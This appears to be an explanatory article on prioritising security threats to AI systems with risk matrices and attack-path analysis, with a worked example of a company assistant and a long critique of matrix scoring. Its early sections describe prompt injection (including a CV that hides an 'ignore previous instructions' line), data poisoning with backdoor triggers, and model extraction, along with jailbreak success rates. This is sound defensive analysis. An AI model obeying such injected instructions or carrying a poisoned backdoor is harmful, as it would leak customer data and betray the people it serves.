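# Ranking security threats to AI systems: likelihood-impact matrices and attack-path analysis

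## What is being ranked, and what are the two methods?

Threat ranking means ordering the possible attacks on a system so that a security team with limited money and staff can decide what to fix first. This is harder for AI systems because they have the weaknesses of ordinary software and several of their own. Teams commonly rank threats with either a likelihood-impact matrix or attack-path analysis.

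The 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes risk assessment as identifying, estimating and prioritising risks. A team can then reduce a risk, pass it to someone else, such as an insurer, drop the feature that causes it, or accept it. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from an open community of security practitioners, advises starting with the highest-risk threats and with controls that are cheap and quick. A team can rule out some threats before scoring them. For example, a company whose training data is not sensitive has no reason to pay for defences against people reconstructing that data, but OWASP warns of many cases where teams have defended against threats that did not matter to them.

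### The terms

A threat is something an attacker could do that would harm the system, its owner or its users. A vulnerability is a specific weakness that an attack exploits. A threat may involve several vulnerabilities, and different threats may involve the same one. NIST also counts accidents, hardware faults and storms as sources of threats, but a ranking of attacks leaves them out.

Likelihood is the probability that someone attempts an attack and succeeds within a stated period, such as the next year. NIST describes a three-step estimate: how likely someone is to start the attack, how likely the attack is to cause harm once started, and then the two combined. With real probabilities the combination is a multiplication:

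likelihood = (chance of an attempt) × (chance of success, given an attempt)

Exploitability concerns only the second factor, how easy an attack is to carry out once someone attempts it. Suppose one attack works nine times in ten, but there is only a 2% chance that anyone will try it this year. Its likelihood is 1.8%. If another attack works only one time in ten but someone is certain to try it this year, its likelihood is 10%. The harder attack is therefore more than five times as likely.

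The evidence for the two factors also differs. A team can learn much about exploitability by attacking its own system. The chance of an attempt depends on the attackers, and NIST bases it on their intent, capability and choice of targets.

Impact is the size of the harm if the attack succeeds, whether that harm falls on the organisation, its customers or outsiders. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, both measured on real numerical scales. A 2% chance of losing $500,000 and a 40% chance of losing $25,000 therefore have the same expected loss, $10,000. Expected loss is the obvious measure to rank by, although a firm that could not survive the larger loss might sensibly rank that threat first. Few teams have figures good enough to calculate it directly, and NIST cautions that a numerical assessment loses much of its rigour when subjective judgements are hidden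 in it.

### The main attacks on AI systems

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may obey. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when the target is an agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as running code. Dziemian (2026), writing for the security firm Gray Swan, described a competition in which 464 people made more than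 272,000 attempts at indirect injection against 13 leading models, and none of the models proved immune.

Poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from or retrieves. The attacker may want the model to perform badly in general, or to misbehave only when a chosen word or phrase appears, which is known as a backdoor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, describes one inexpensive way to poison training data. Some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace their content. The poisoned share of the data can be quite small.

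Model extraction is copying a model by querying it. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker sends many queries, collects the answers and trains a substitute to imitate them. An attacker who breaks into the server where the model is stored can take its files instead. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards further attacks, because an attacker who holds a model can study it and design stronger attacks on it.

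Evasion means altering an input so that a model makes the wrong decision. Unlike prompt injection, it uses data rather than instructions. For example, spammers add certain words to a message so that a filter lets it through, and researchers have altered a stop sign's appearance so that a vision system reads it as a speed limit sign.

Resource exhaustion means overloading the system with many requests, or with requests that each need an unusually large amount of computation. The service slows down or stops, or the owner receives a very large bill.

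Ordinary intrusion covers the attacks that any computer system faces, such as stealing a password, exploiting an unpatched operating system or getting in through a badly configured network. AI systems face them too because their models run on servers, read from databases and depend on other people's software libraries.

### Why AI systems are awkward to rank

A model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work on the next attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model from the AI company Anthropic. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures would be about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The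 much lower measured figure at a hundred attempts suggests that some attacks fail however often the attacker repeats them, while others succeed quickly.

The setting matters as much as persistence. Anthropic's next version, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. An assessor who gives "prompt injection" a single exploitability rating therefore assumes a particular setting and number of attempts.

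Such measurements also go out of date. CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, resisted attacks from earlier tests much better than its predecessor did. But attacks that testers then developed for the new version succeeded far more often. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* accordingly advises teams to consider a range of behaviours, including rare severe failures, instead of one predictable outcome.

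A second difficulty is that instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. Database software had a similar flaw, which attackers exploited by typing commands into web forms (SQL injection). Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats data as a command. David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent cure, because a model only predicts the next piece of text and doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. Unlike a patch for an ordinary bug, which can take the threat off the list, a defence against prompt injection only lowers the threat's likelihood or impact, so the threat must be ranked again. In a system with tools, David C rates the impact as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

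Attacks on a model also often begin with an ordinary intrusion. OWASP gives the example of someone who hacks into a training database, plants poisoned samples, waits for the next round of training and then sends the inputs that trigger the corrupted behaviour. In another of its examples, an attacker breaks into a development environment and steals the model to rehearse attacks on it. In the first example, the chance of poisoning depends on the chance of the break-in, and a list that shows them as two separate threats hides that connection. NIST's guide recommends analysing related vulnerabilities together, because an attacker can reach some of them only after exploiting others. The division of labour in many organisations can make this connection harder to see. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, warns that assessors whose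 criteria come from conventional IT may miss the threats specific to AI.

### An example: the company assistant

A hypothetical company gives its staff an assistant built around a language model. The assistant reads staff email and shared documents, and it can query customer records and send email. Every quarter the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on a new set of the company's own examples and stores the new version on its servers. The security team has four threats to rank.

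| Threat | What the attacker does | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| A. Indirect prompt injection | Puts instructions in an email or shared document, so that the assistant looks up customer records and sends them out | Customer data leaves the company |
| B. Poisoned fine-tuning data | Slips doctored examples into the data for the next quarterly round | The model misbehaves, perhaps only when a trigger phrase appears |
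| C. Theft of the fine-tuned model | Copies the model's files, or imitates the model through many queries | The company loses its investment, and the thief can rehearse other attacks in private |
| D. Flooding with costly requests | Sends requests that use up computing capacity | The assistant slows or stops, and costs rise |

Evasion has no row because nobody relies on this assistant to classify anything. Ordinary intrusion has no row either, but it is a likely first step in B and C, which require access to the company's data or servers, or at least to a staff account. Threat A needs no break-in, since anyone who knows an employee's address can get text into the model. OWASP lists three things an attacker needs to steal data this way: a means of getting text into the model, a model with access to sensitive data, and a route for sending the data out. The assistant provides all three. If it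 had no way to send anything to an outsider, by email or otherwise, threat A would be only theoretical.

### The two methods

A risk matrix is a grid that combines a likelihood rating and an impact rating into a risk level. The team rates each threat on both, often from 1 to 5, then multiplies the ratings or reads the level off the grid. Threats with the highest results rank first. For the assistant, this produces one score each for A, B, C and D.

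Attack-path analysis starts from something the attacker wants, such as a copy of the customer records, and traces the sequences of steps that lead to it. The team scores how hard each step is and combines the scores along each path to find the easiest one. The team often draws the result as an attack tree, with the goal at the root and the steps towards it below.

NIST's guide accommodates both methods, describing ratings from very low to very high and mentioning attack trees as a more rigorous technique that can show how one event changes the likelihood of another. But the team needs different information for each. For a matrix, it has to judge likelihood, which includes the chance that anyone will attack at all. A path analysis that scores only the difficulty of the steps measures exploitability, so the team has to get estimates of attempts and of the harm at the end of the path from elsewhere.

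## How does a likelihood-impact matrix score a threat?

To build a risk matrix, a team lists the threats, defines its rating levels, rates each threat for likelihood and impact, and combines the two ratings. It then colours the cells of the grid, usually from green to red, and decides which levels require action. The coloured grid is often called a heat map, and OWASP's *AI Security Overview* describes it as the common way organisations compare AI risks.

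### The procedure

The list needs specific entries. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) argues that nobody can sensibly rate "compromise of sensitive information", because espionage by a competitor, a briefcase stolen from a car and an email sent to the wrong address differ in likelihood, consequences and remedy. He recommends naming the consequence, the asset, the source and the event. For the company assistant, "prompt injection" is too vague. A better entry would be "an outsider hides instructions in an email, the assistant sends out customer records, and the company faces claims and fines".

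The team then defines its levels, since people differ over what "likely" or "serious" means. NIST's guide defines a moderate impact as one that leaves the organisation able to perform its main functions, but much less effectively. A high impact leaves it unable to perform at least one of them. Likelihood is harder to define. NIST gives frequencies for accidents, where "moderate" means one to ten times a year, but only phrases such as "somewhat likely" for deliberate attacks.

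To rate likelihood, the team can consider how many people might attack, what they would gain, what access and tools they have, how likely they are to be caught, and what past incidents show. Impact is awkward to rate because one attack can have several outcomes. The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, a guide written for ordinary software, recommends assuming the worst case. Talbot prefers the worst *credible* case, and would enter a minor and a major outcome as separate risks if both matter. Either way, the two ratings must describe the same outcome. Suppose injected text often makes the assistant garble a summary but rarely makes it leak the whole customer database. If the team combines the likelihood of a garbled summary with the impact of a leak, it will overstate the risk.

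### Looking up the risk level or multiplying

A team can multiply the two ratings or use a lookup table, in which somebody has already decided the risk level for every pair.

NIST uses lookup tables. The first turns its two likelihood ratings, for an attempt and for success, into an overall likelihood. The second combines that with impact:

| | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Moderate likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
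|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high impact | Low | Moderate | High | Very high | Very high |
| High impact | Low | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate impact | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low impact | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Very low impact | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

This grid gives impact more weight than likelihood. A threat with very low likelihood and very high impact is a low risk, while one with very high likelihood and very low impact is a very low risk. Multiplying likelihood by impact on a scale of 1 to 5 would give both threats a score of 5. With a lookup table, an organisation can choose how seriously to take rare disasters, but it must defend its choice for each cell.

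NIST also offers numerical bands for its ratings, from 0 to 100. It describes likelihood here as a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, not as a statistical quantity, even though the numbers resemble percentages. The bands are uneven, with "moderate" covering 21 to 79 and "very high" only 96 to 100.

### The assistant's scores

Suppose the security team rates the likelihood and impact of the four threats to the assistant from 1 to 5. It gives A, indirect prompt injection, a likelihood of 4 because any outsider can email the staff and keep trying, and an impact of 4 because customer data would leave the company. B, poisoned fine-tuning data, gets a likelihood of 2 because the attacker must first reach the data, and an impact of 5 because a corrupted model could misbehave for months in any task. C, theft of the model, also requires access, and the loss would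 be serious but not ruinous. D, flooding with costly requests, is easy to attempt and would mostly slow the service and increase the bill.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Product | Level in NIST's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Indirect prompt injection | 4 | 4 | 16 | High |
| B. Poisoned fine-tuning data | 2 | 5 | 10 | Moderate |
| C. Theft of the fine-tuned model | 2 | 4 | 8 | Low |
| D. Flooding with costly requests | 4 | 2 | 8 | Low |

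For the last column, 1 counts as very low and 5 as very high. Both methods rank the threats in the same order, with C and D tied, although C is a rare, serious loss and D is a frequent, small one. The company might insure against C or keep the model's files on a better-protected server, whereas limiting requests would deal with much of D. If the company requires action on scores of 10 or above, it must treat A and B but may leave C and D alone. Lowering the threshold to 8 adds both C and D, since no threshold can separate equal scores.

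For threats with similar scores, NIST suggests also asking what the total cost would be if the threat happened repeatedly and whether it would make other threats more likely. The first question could move D up the list. The second applies more to C, because a thief can use the stolen model to rehearse prompt injection. NIST recommends giving such linked risks higher priority.

Some teams add the ratings instead. Talbot adds them in his example and writes that multiplying would give the same priorities. This is true for his four threats, whose sums are 8, 7, 6 and 6, but not in general. For example, ratings of 1 and 5 have a larger sum than 2 and 3 but a smaller product.

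### The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology

A single likelihood rating depends heavily on the assessor's impression. The OWASP methodology divides likelihood and impact into eight factors each, which the assessor rates from 0 to 9. The first four likelihood factors describe the attackers, and the other four the vulnerability. The last column below gives illustrative ratings for threat A.

| Likelihood factor | Options and their ratings | A |
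|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | 1 none; 3 some; 5 advanced computer user; 6 networking and programming; 9 penetration testing | 6 |
| Motive | 1 little or no reward; 4 possible reward; 9 high reward | 9 |
| Opportunity | 0 needs full access or costly resources; 4 needs special access or resources; 7 needs some; 9 needs none | 9 |
| Size of the group | 2 developers or system administrators; 4 intranet users; 5 partners; 6 logged-in users; 9 anyone on the internet | 9 |
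| Ease of discovery | 1 practically impossible; 3 difficult; 7 easy; 9 automated tools exist | 7 |
| Ease of exploit | 1 theoretical; 3 difficult; 5 easy; 9 automated tools exist | 5 |
| Awareness of the vulnerability | 1 unknown; 4 hidden; 6 obvious; 9 public knowledge | 9 |
| Intrusion detection | 1 active detection; 3 logs that someone reviews; 8 logs that nobody reviews; 9 no logs | 8 |

The likelihood is the average of the eight ratings. For A it is 62 ÷ 8 = 7.75. An average below 3 is low, 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high, so A's likelihood is high.

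Four of the impact factors are technical and four concern the business:

| Impact factor | Options and their ratings | A |
|---|---|---|
| *Technical:* confidentiality | 2 a little non-sensitive data exposed; 6 a little critical data, or a lot of non-sensitive data; 7 a lot of critical data; 9 everything | 7 |
| Integrity | 1 a little data slightly corrupted; 3 a little seriously corrupted; 5 a lot slightly; 7 a lot seriously; 9 all data ruined | 1 |
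| Availability | 1 brief loss of secondary services; 5 brief loss of primary or extensive loss of secondary services; 7 extensive loss of primary services; 9 total loss | 1 |
| Accountability | 1 attacker fully traceable; 7 possibly traceable; 9 anonymous | 7 |
| *Business:* financial damage | 1 less than the cost of a fix; 3 minor effect on annual profit; 7 significant effect; 9 bankruptcy | 7 |
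| Reputation | 1 minimal damage; 4 loss of major accounts; 5 loss of goodwill; 9 damage to the brand | 5 |
| Non-compliance | 2 minor violation; 5 clear violation; 7 high-profile violation | 5 |
| Privacy | 3 one person's data exposed; 5 hundreds of people's; 7 thousands; 9 millions | 7 |

The assessor averages each group of four separately. A's technical impact is 4, which is medium, and its business impact is 6, which is high. OWASP's rule is to use the business figure when the assessor has good information about the business, and the technical figure otherwise. A final table gives the severity:

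| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

Threat A therefore only just rates as critical. If the leak exposed hundreds of people instead of thousands, the business impact would fall to 5.5 and the severity to high. NIST warns about such borderline cases in its own method because the choice of band can change the priorities considerably.

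In OWASP's worked example, a likelihood of 4.375 (medium) and a technical impact of 7.25 (high) would make the severity high, but a business impact of only 2.25 reduces it to low. Several ratings in the example fall between the listed options, so assessors evidently don't have to choose one of them.

Averaging can also let other ratings offset a factor that should be decisive. An attack that is only "theoretical" scores 1 for ease of exploit, but if the other seven factors score 9, its likelihood is 8, or high. An attack that exposes every record but damages nothing else can still be rated medium for technical impact. Teams can reduce these problems by giving some factors more weight. OWASP also invites them to add factors, rewrite the options and adjust the scores until the results match the judgement of a team of experts. These changes should make the model more consistent, but its agreement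 with the experts is not evidence that they were right.

The next step is to decide what to fix, and OWASP points out that some risks are not worth the cost of fixing. A control that costs $100,000 and prevents $2,000 of fraud a year would take 50 years to pay for itself, unless the fraud also harmed the company's reputation.

The current text opens with a disclaimer that the weighting of attackers' skill has been debated for years and that no further edits on that point will be accepted. It refers readers to methods it describes as more mature, popular or well established, including NIST's guide. The skill factor is easy to misread. It rates how skilled the attackers are, so more skill means a higher likelihood. An assessor who takes it to mean the skill that the attack *requires* would use the scale backwards.

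### A survey of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applied the same two ideas, severity and likelihood, to AI risks in general. It used a Delphi survey of 272 experts from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

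For each risk, every expert in the survey divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years, rather than choosing a single likelihood and a single impact. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, defined the levels for ten kinds of harm. For example, a "substantial" financial loss was $1 million to $100 million, and a "catastrophic" one was at least $100 billion. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody adds new safeguards, then assuming that governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures.

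MIT FutureTech's online chart, *Severity × Likelihood*, plots the results. The horizontal position is the probability-weighted average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5. The vertical position is the probability of substantial harm or worse. In the site's example, the probabilities of the five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, are 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, which gives a severity of 2.55 and a likelihood of 50%.

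The chart resembles a risk matrix, but both coordinates come from the same set of probabilities, so each limits the other. A risk with a 50% chance of substantial harm or worse, for example, must have an average severity between 2 and 3.5. A harm that is certain but minor, like a more extreme version of threat D, would appear at the bottom of the chart with a likelihood of zero, whereas an ordinary matrix would give it the highest likelihood.

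Without new safeguards, the five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The differences in average severity are tiny, and the top three are equal to two decimal places. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, and five remained above 10% with practical safeguards. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise beliefs and are not measured frequencies. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The ranking also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI was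 twentieth by severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most.

A security team cannot use MIT's survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, to decide whether to deal with prompt injection before poisoning, because it groups attacks on models, software tools and hardware into one of its 24 categories, "AI security vulnerabilities and attacks". "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to attack others, not attacks on AI systems.

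### The practical case for the matrix

The main arguments for the matrix are that it is quick and needs little data. A company with a new assistant has no history of attacks on it, but its staff can still judge that poisoning is less likely than a malicious email. Talbot, who helped build software that produces risk matrices, thinks they work well in a workshop with a good facilitator. He writes that they are "still one of the best practical tools that we have".

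A matrix also puts very different risks on one page, so a manager can see at once which ones the team considers urgent. The threats to the assistant, for example, include a data leak, a corrupted model, a theft and a slow service. Talbot shows how a single chart can also mark changes in each risk, the team's confidence in its rating, and the cost of further treatment.

Talbot also values the discussion, which he says is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". If one team member gives poisoning a likelihood of 2 and another gives it 4, they have to explain why. Perhaps the second was thinking of a contractor who can already edit the training examples. OWASP, by contrast, presents a rating system as a way to end arguments about priorities. In practice, teams using a matrix probably argue about the ratings instead, where a disagreement about facts is easier to spot.

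Talbot's example is a leaking pipe in an office kitchen. The assessors first rate a minor injury from the wet floor as unlikely. Then they check the records, find more than seven such accidents in ten years, and raise the likelihood rating. They also raise the impact rating because they realize an accident would lead to an internal inquiry. The risk is still low, but a plumber costs so little that the company should mend the pipe anyway. Talbot therefore wants teams to compare the costs and benefits of treatment separately, and not to allocate money by the matrix alone.

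Talbot accepts that matrices have mathematical flaws, but argues that most of them matter only when a team uses a matrix on its own. He says a top-ten risk needs attention whether it ranks third or fourth. This defence is reasonable if the team can treat all ten risks, but weaker if it can treat only three. Talbot also expects independent teams to reach similar rankings if they define the risks and levels well, though he offers no trial in which they did.

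## When does a matrix put threats in the wrong order?

A matrix puts two threats in the wrong order when it gives the higher score to the one with the lower expected loss. This can happen even if the team rates every threat correctly, because each rating is a label for a range of values, but the matrix multiplies the ratings as if they were quantities.

### Multiplying ordinal ratings

Ratings from 1 to 5 form an ordinal scale, so a 4 is more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) points out that nobody would try to multiply "high" by "low", yet the multiplication looks reasonable once numbers replace the words.

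When a matrix multiplies likelihood by impact, the choice of numbers can decide the ranking. Suppose a team gives one threat a 2 for both likelihood and impact, and another a 1 for likelihood and a 3 for impact. The products are 4 and 3, so the first threat ranks higher. If the team relabels levels 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 3 and 9, the levels keep their order but both products become 9. With the labels 1, 3 and 10, the products are 9 and 10, so the second threat ranks higher.

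The company assistant's ranking is just as sensitive to how the impact levels are numbered. Prompt injection scored 16, poisoning 10, and model theft and flooding 8 each. If the company kept its likelihood ratings and each threat's impact level, but numbered the five impact levels 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, poisoning would come first with 162, followed by prompt injection with 108, theft with 54 and flooding with 12.

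*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2013) criticizes how the oil and gas industry uses the method. It takes a published example with three things that can go wrong when drilling a well and changes their ranking just by numbering the levels in the opposite direction. The expected losses in the table use the paper's midpoint for each range of losses, including an assumed $50 million for a blowout.

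| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 | $1.2 million |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 | $2.5 million |

In the usual numbering, 6 is worst, so the highest product ranks first and the blowout comes last. This is exactly the reverse of the order by expected loss. If 1 is worst, the lowest product ranks first, and so the blowout does too. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them would give the same order in both directions, but that order would still depend on how the team numbered the levels.

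### Range compression and rank reversal

Better numbering can't solve the whole problem, because a rating also discards the differences within a level. Suppose a likelihood of 3 means 10% to 30% a year, and an impact of 4 means $1 million to $10 million:

| Threat | Probability in a year | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11% | $1.1 million | 3 × 4 = 12 | $121,000 |
| Y | 9% | $9 million | 2 × 4 = 8 | $810,000 |
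| Z | 29% | $9.9 million | 3 × 4 = 12 | $2,871,000 |

The matrix shows range compression by giving X and Z the same score, although Z's expected loss is almost 24 times as large. It also shows rank reversal by placing X above Y, whose expected loss is nearly seven times X's. This happens because X's likelihood and impact are barely high enough for their levels, while Y's are near the top of theirs. A company that acts on scores of 10 or more would address X but not Y.

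Compression is worst when the top level has no upper limit. Thomas and colleagues note that a $20 million loss and a $50 billion loss would both count as "catastrophic" in the drilling matrix.

A matrix can overrate either frequent or rare events. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 6 and the plane 4, but the car loses 26 litres a year and the plane 200. In another of his examples, a machine that spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour gets a lower rating under a US military standard than one that spills ten pounds once a week. The small spills total 52.5 pounds a week.

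### Cox's rules for colouring a grid

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines how far a well-designed grid could avoid such errors. It takes expected loss as the true measure of risk and proposes three rules. A blog post on Eight to Late, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains these rules for a grid whose axes both run from 0 to 1 in equal steps.

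Weak consistency requires every threat in a red cell to have a larger expected loss than every threat in a green cell. This means that a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. The combinations of likelihood and impact that produce a given expected loss form a curve that slopes downwards across the grid. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so one of these curves would cross any edge between a red and a green cell, and some points in the green cell would have a larger expected loss than some in the red cell. The grid therefore needs at least three colours. The bottom row and left column also cannot contain red cells, because cells there extend down to zero likelihood or zero impact, where the expected loss is tiny.

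Betweenness requires any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red cell to pass through a cell of another colour, so that a small increase in likelihood and impact never takes a threat straight from green to red. No two-by-two grid can meet this requirement.

Consistent colouring would ideally give equal risks the same colour, but it can't, because curves of equal risk don't follow the edges of the cells. Cox therefore applies the rule only to red and green cells. A cell is red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in a green cell. The reverse holds for green. Intermediate colours are for cells that lie between red and green cells or contain risks that overlap with both.

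Together the rules force the whole bottom row and left column to be green, and keep red out of the next row and column. With three colours, a four-by-four grid can then have only one design:

| | Lowest impact | Second | Third | Highest impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Third | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Second | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
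| Lowest likelihood | Green | Green | Green | Green |

In a three-by-three grid, only the top right cell can be red. Krisper adds that a five-by-five grid has two possible designs.

Many organisations would dislike these colours because, with equal steps, the lowest likelihood level covers everything up to 25%, so an attack with a 20% chance of ruining the company would be green. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) objects more generally that probability and outcome alone leave out how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each loss. A grid that breaks Cox's rules may therefore reflect a deliberate choice to give rare disasters extra weight, as NIST's lookup table does.

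Even a grid that follows the rules can rank few pairs of threats with certainty. If two threats share a colour, or one of them is yellow, either could have the larger expected loss. If threats were spread evenly over the four-by-four grid above, only 22% of random pairs would consist of one red and one green threat. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example fewer than 10%. The remaining comparisons are uncertain but not necessarily wrong. A red threat probably has a larger expected loss than a yellow one, but the colours cannot guarantee it.

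### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox also constructed a case in which the matrix is, in his phrase, "worse than useless". Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out how it works. The more severe an event is, the less often it happens, according to a simple formula:

frequency = z − severity

If z is 0.75, each event's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. Suppose a two-by-two grid divides each axis into low and high at 0.5. An event with one high rating is a medium risk, and an event with two low ratings is a low risk. No event can have two high ratings, because its frequency and severity would then add up to at least 1.

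| Event | Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Because likelihood and impact have a fixed sum in this example, their product is largest when they are equal. The events in the middle therefore carry the most risk, but the matrix gives them the lowest rating. Every event rated "low" has a product above 0.125, and every event rated "medium" has a product below it. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between the two ratings wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right.

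Threats to AI systems plausibly resemble this case in part. For the assistant, flooding is likely but mild, while poisoning and theft are rarer and more serious. Defences strengthen the pattern because owners try hardest to prevent the attacks that would hurt them most. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) describes the same relationship as common in terrorism assessments. Indirect prompt injection, which the team rated 4 on both scales, is an exception. The doubtful part of the assistant's ranking is therefore the order of poisoning, theft and flooding.

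A negative correlation does not always ruin a matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, close to the minimum of −1, but the matrix still put every infection in the right category relative to the others. Its main fault was range compression, with a thousandfold spread of risks in the green cells. The researchers produced reversals only after they added four invented data points based on a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but of limited practical extent in this case. The test is a modest one because their severity figures were judgements, in powers of ten.

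### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Thomas and colleagues looked for these faults in published risk matrices. They searched OnePetro, a library of oil and gas papers, for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers, 407 of them from 2000 or later. From those 407, they kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. They then dropped papers that repeated the same example, which left 30.

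All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's rules. Eight used a design in which a yellow cell could contain a larger expected loss than any red cell. In one illustration, a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow, with an expected loss of $12.5 million, while the largest expected loss among the red examples is $11.25 million. Five papers numbered their levels downwards and 25 upwards, so the reversal in the drilling example could occur in practice.

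The ranking also depended on where the boundaries between levels were set. Thomas and colleagues redrew the probability levels in the drilling example so that each boundary was a fixed multiple of the one before. The blowout tied for first place when the multiple was 2.2 but came last when it was 2.25. The larger multiple raised one boundary from 4.8% to 5.1%, which moved the blowout, with its 5% probability, into the level below.

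Assessors may also crowd threats into the middle of the grid. In the six papers with enough data to check, 83% of probability ratings and 52% of consequence ratings fell between the extremes. Talbot (2023) replies in *Yet another article about risk matrices* that most risks belong there, because organisations have already dealt with the frequent disasters and don't list the trivial problems. That is plausible, but crowding produces more ties whether it comes from bias or good management.

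Talbot also complains that critics choose badly designed matrices. This is a weak answer to the survey by Thomas and colleagues, in which every example had a fault, especially since the surveyed papers presented their matrices as models to follow. But the survey covered one industry and examined only published designs, so it does not measure how often matrices make decisions worse. Thomas and colleagues also knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

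Krisper describes two further problems that matter for new kinds of attack. First, a rating does not record how unsure the team was. One team may have good evidence that an attack has a 12% to 15% chance of success, while another may know only that the chance is between 1% and 60%, yet both may enter a 3. *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence, suggests drawing error bars on the grid, which helps readers of the chart but does not change the score. Second, feedback is slow. Years may pass before a rated event happens, and by then the people who rated it may have left, so nobody learns whether their ratings were any good.

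### Repairs and defences

Some critics want to abolish the matrix. Krisper prefers fully quantitative methods, and Rozell argues that even in an emergency a very simple numerical model, or open reliance on expert judgement, would be better. Cox is more moderate, advising organisations to use matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments", so it is wrong to cite Cox as proof that matrices are useless. But caution alone would not have put X and Y in the right order, since nothing in the scores reveals the error. Cox also holds that organisations cannot allocate resources effectively based on the matrix's categories. Talbot's separate comparison of costs and benefits answers this objection only if it uses information the matrix left out.

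A more substantial repair is to make the levels logarithmic, so that each covers values ten times as large as the one below. Adding ratings then has a definite meaning, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(probability × loss) = log(probability) + log(loss)

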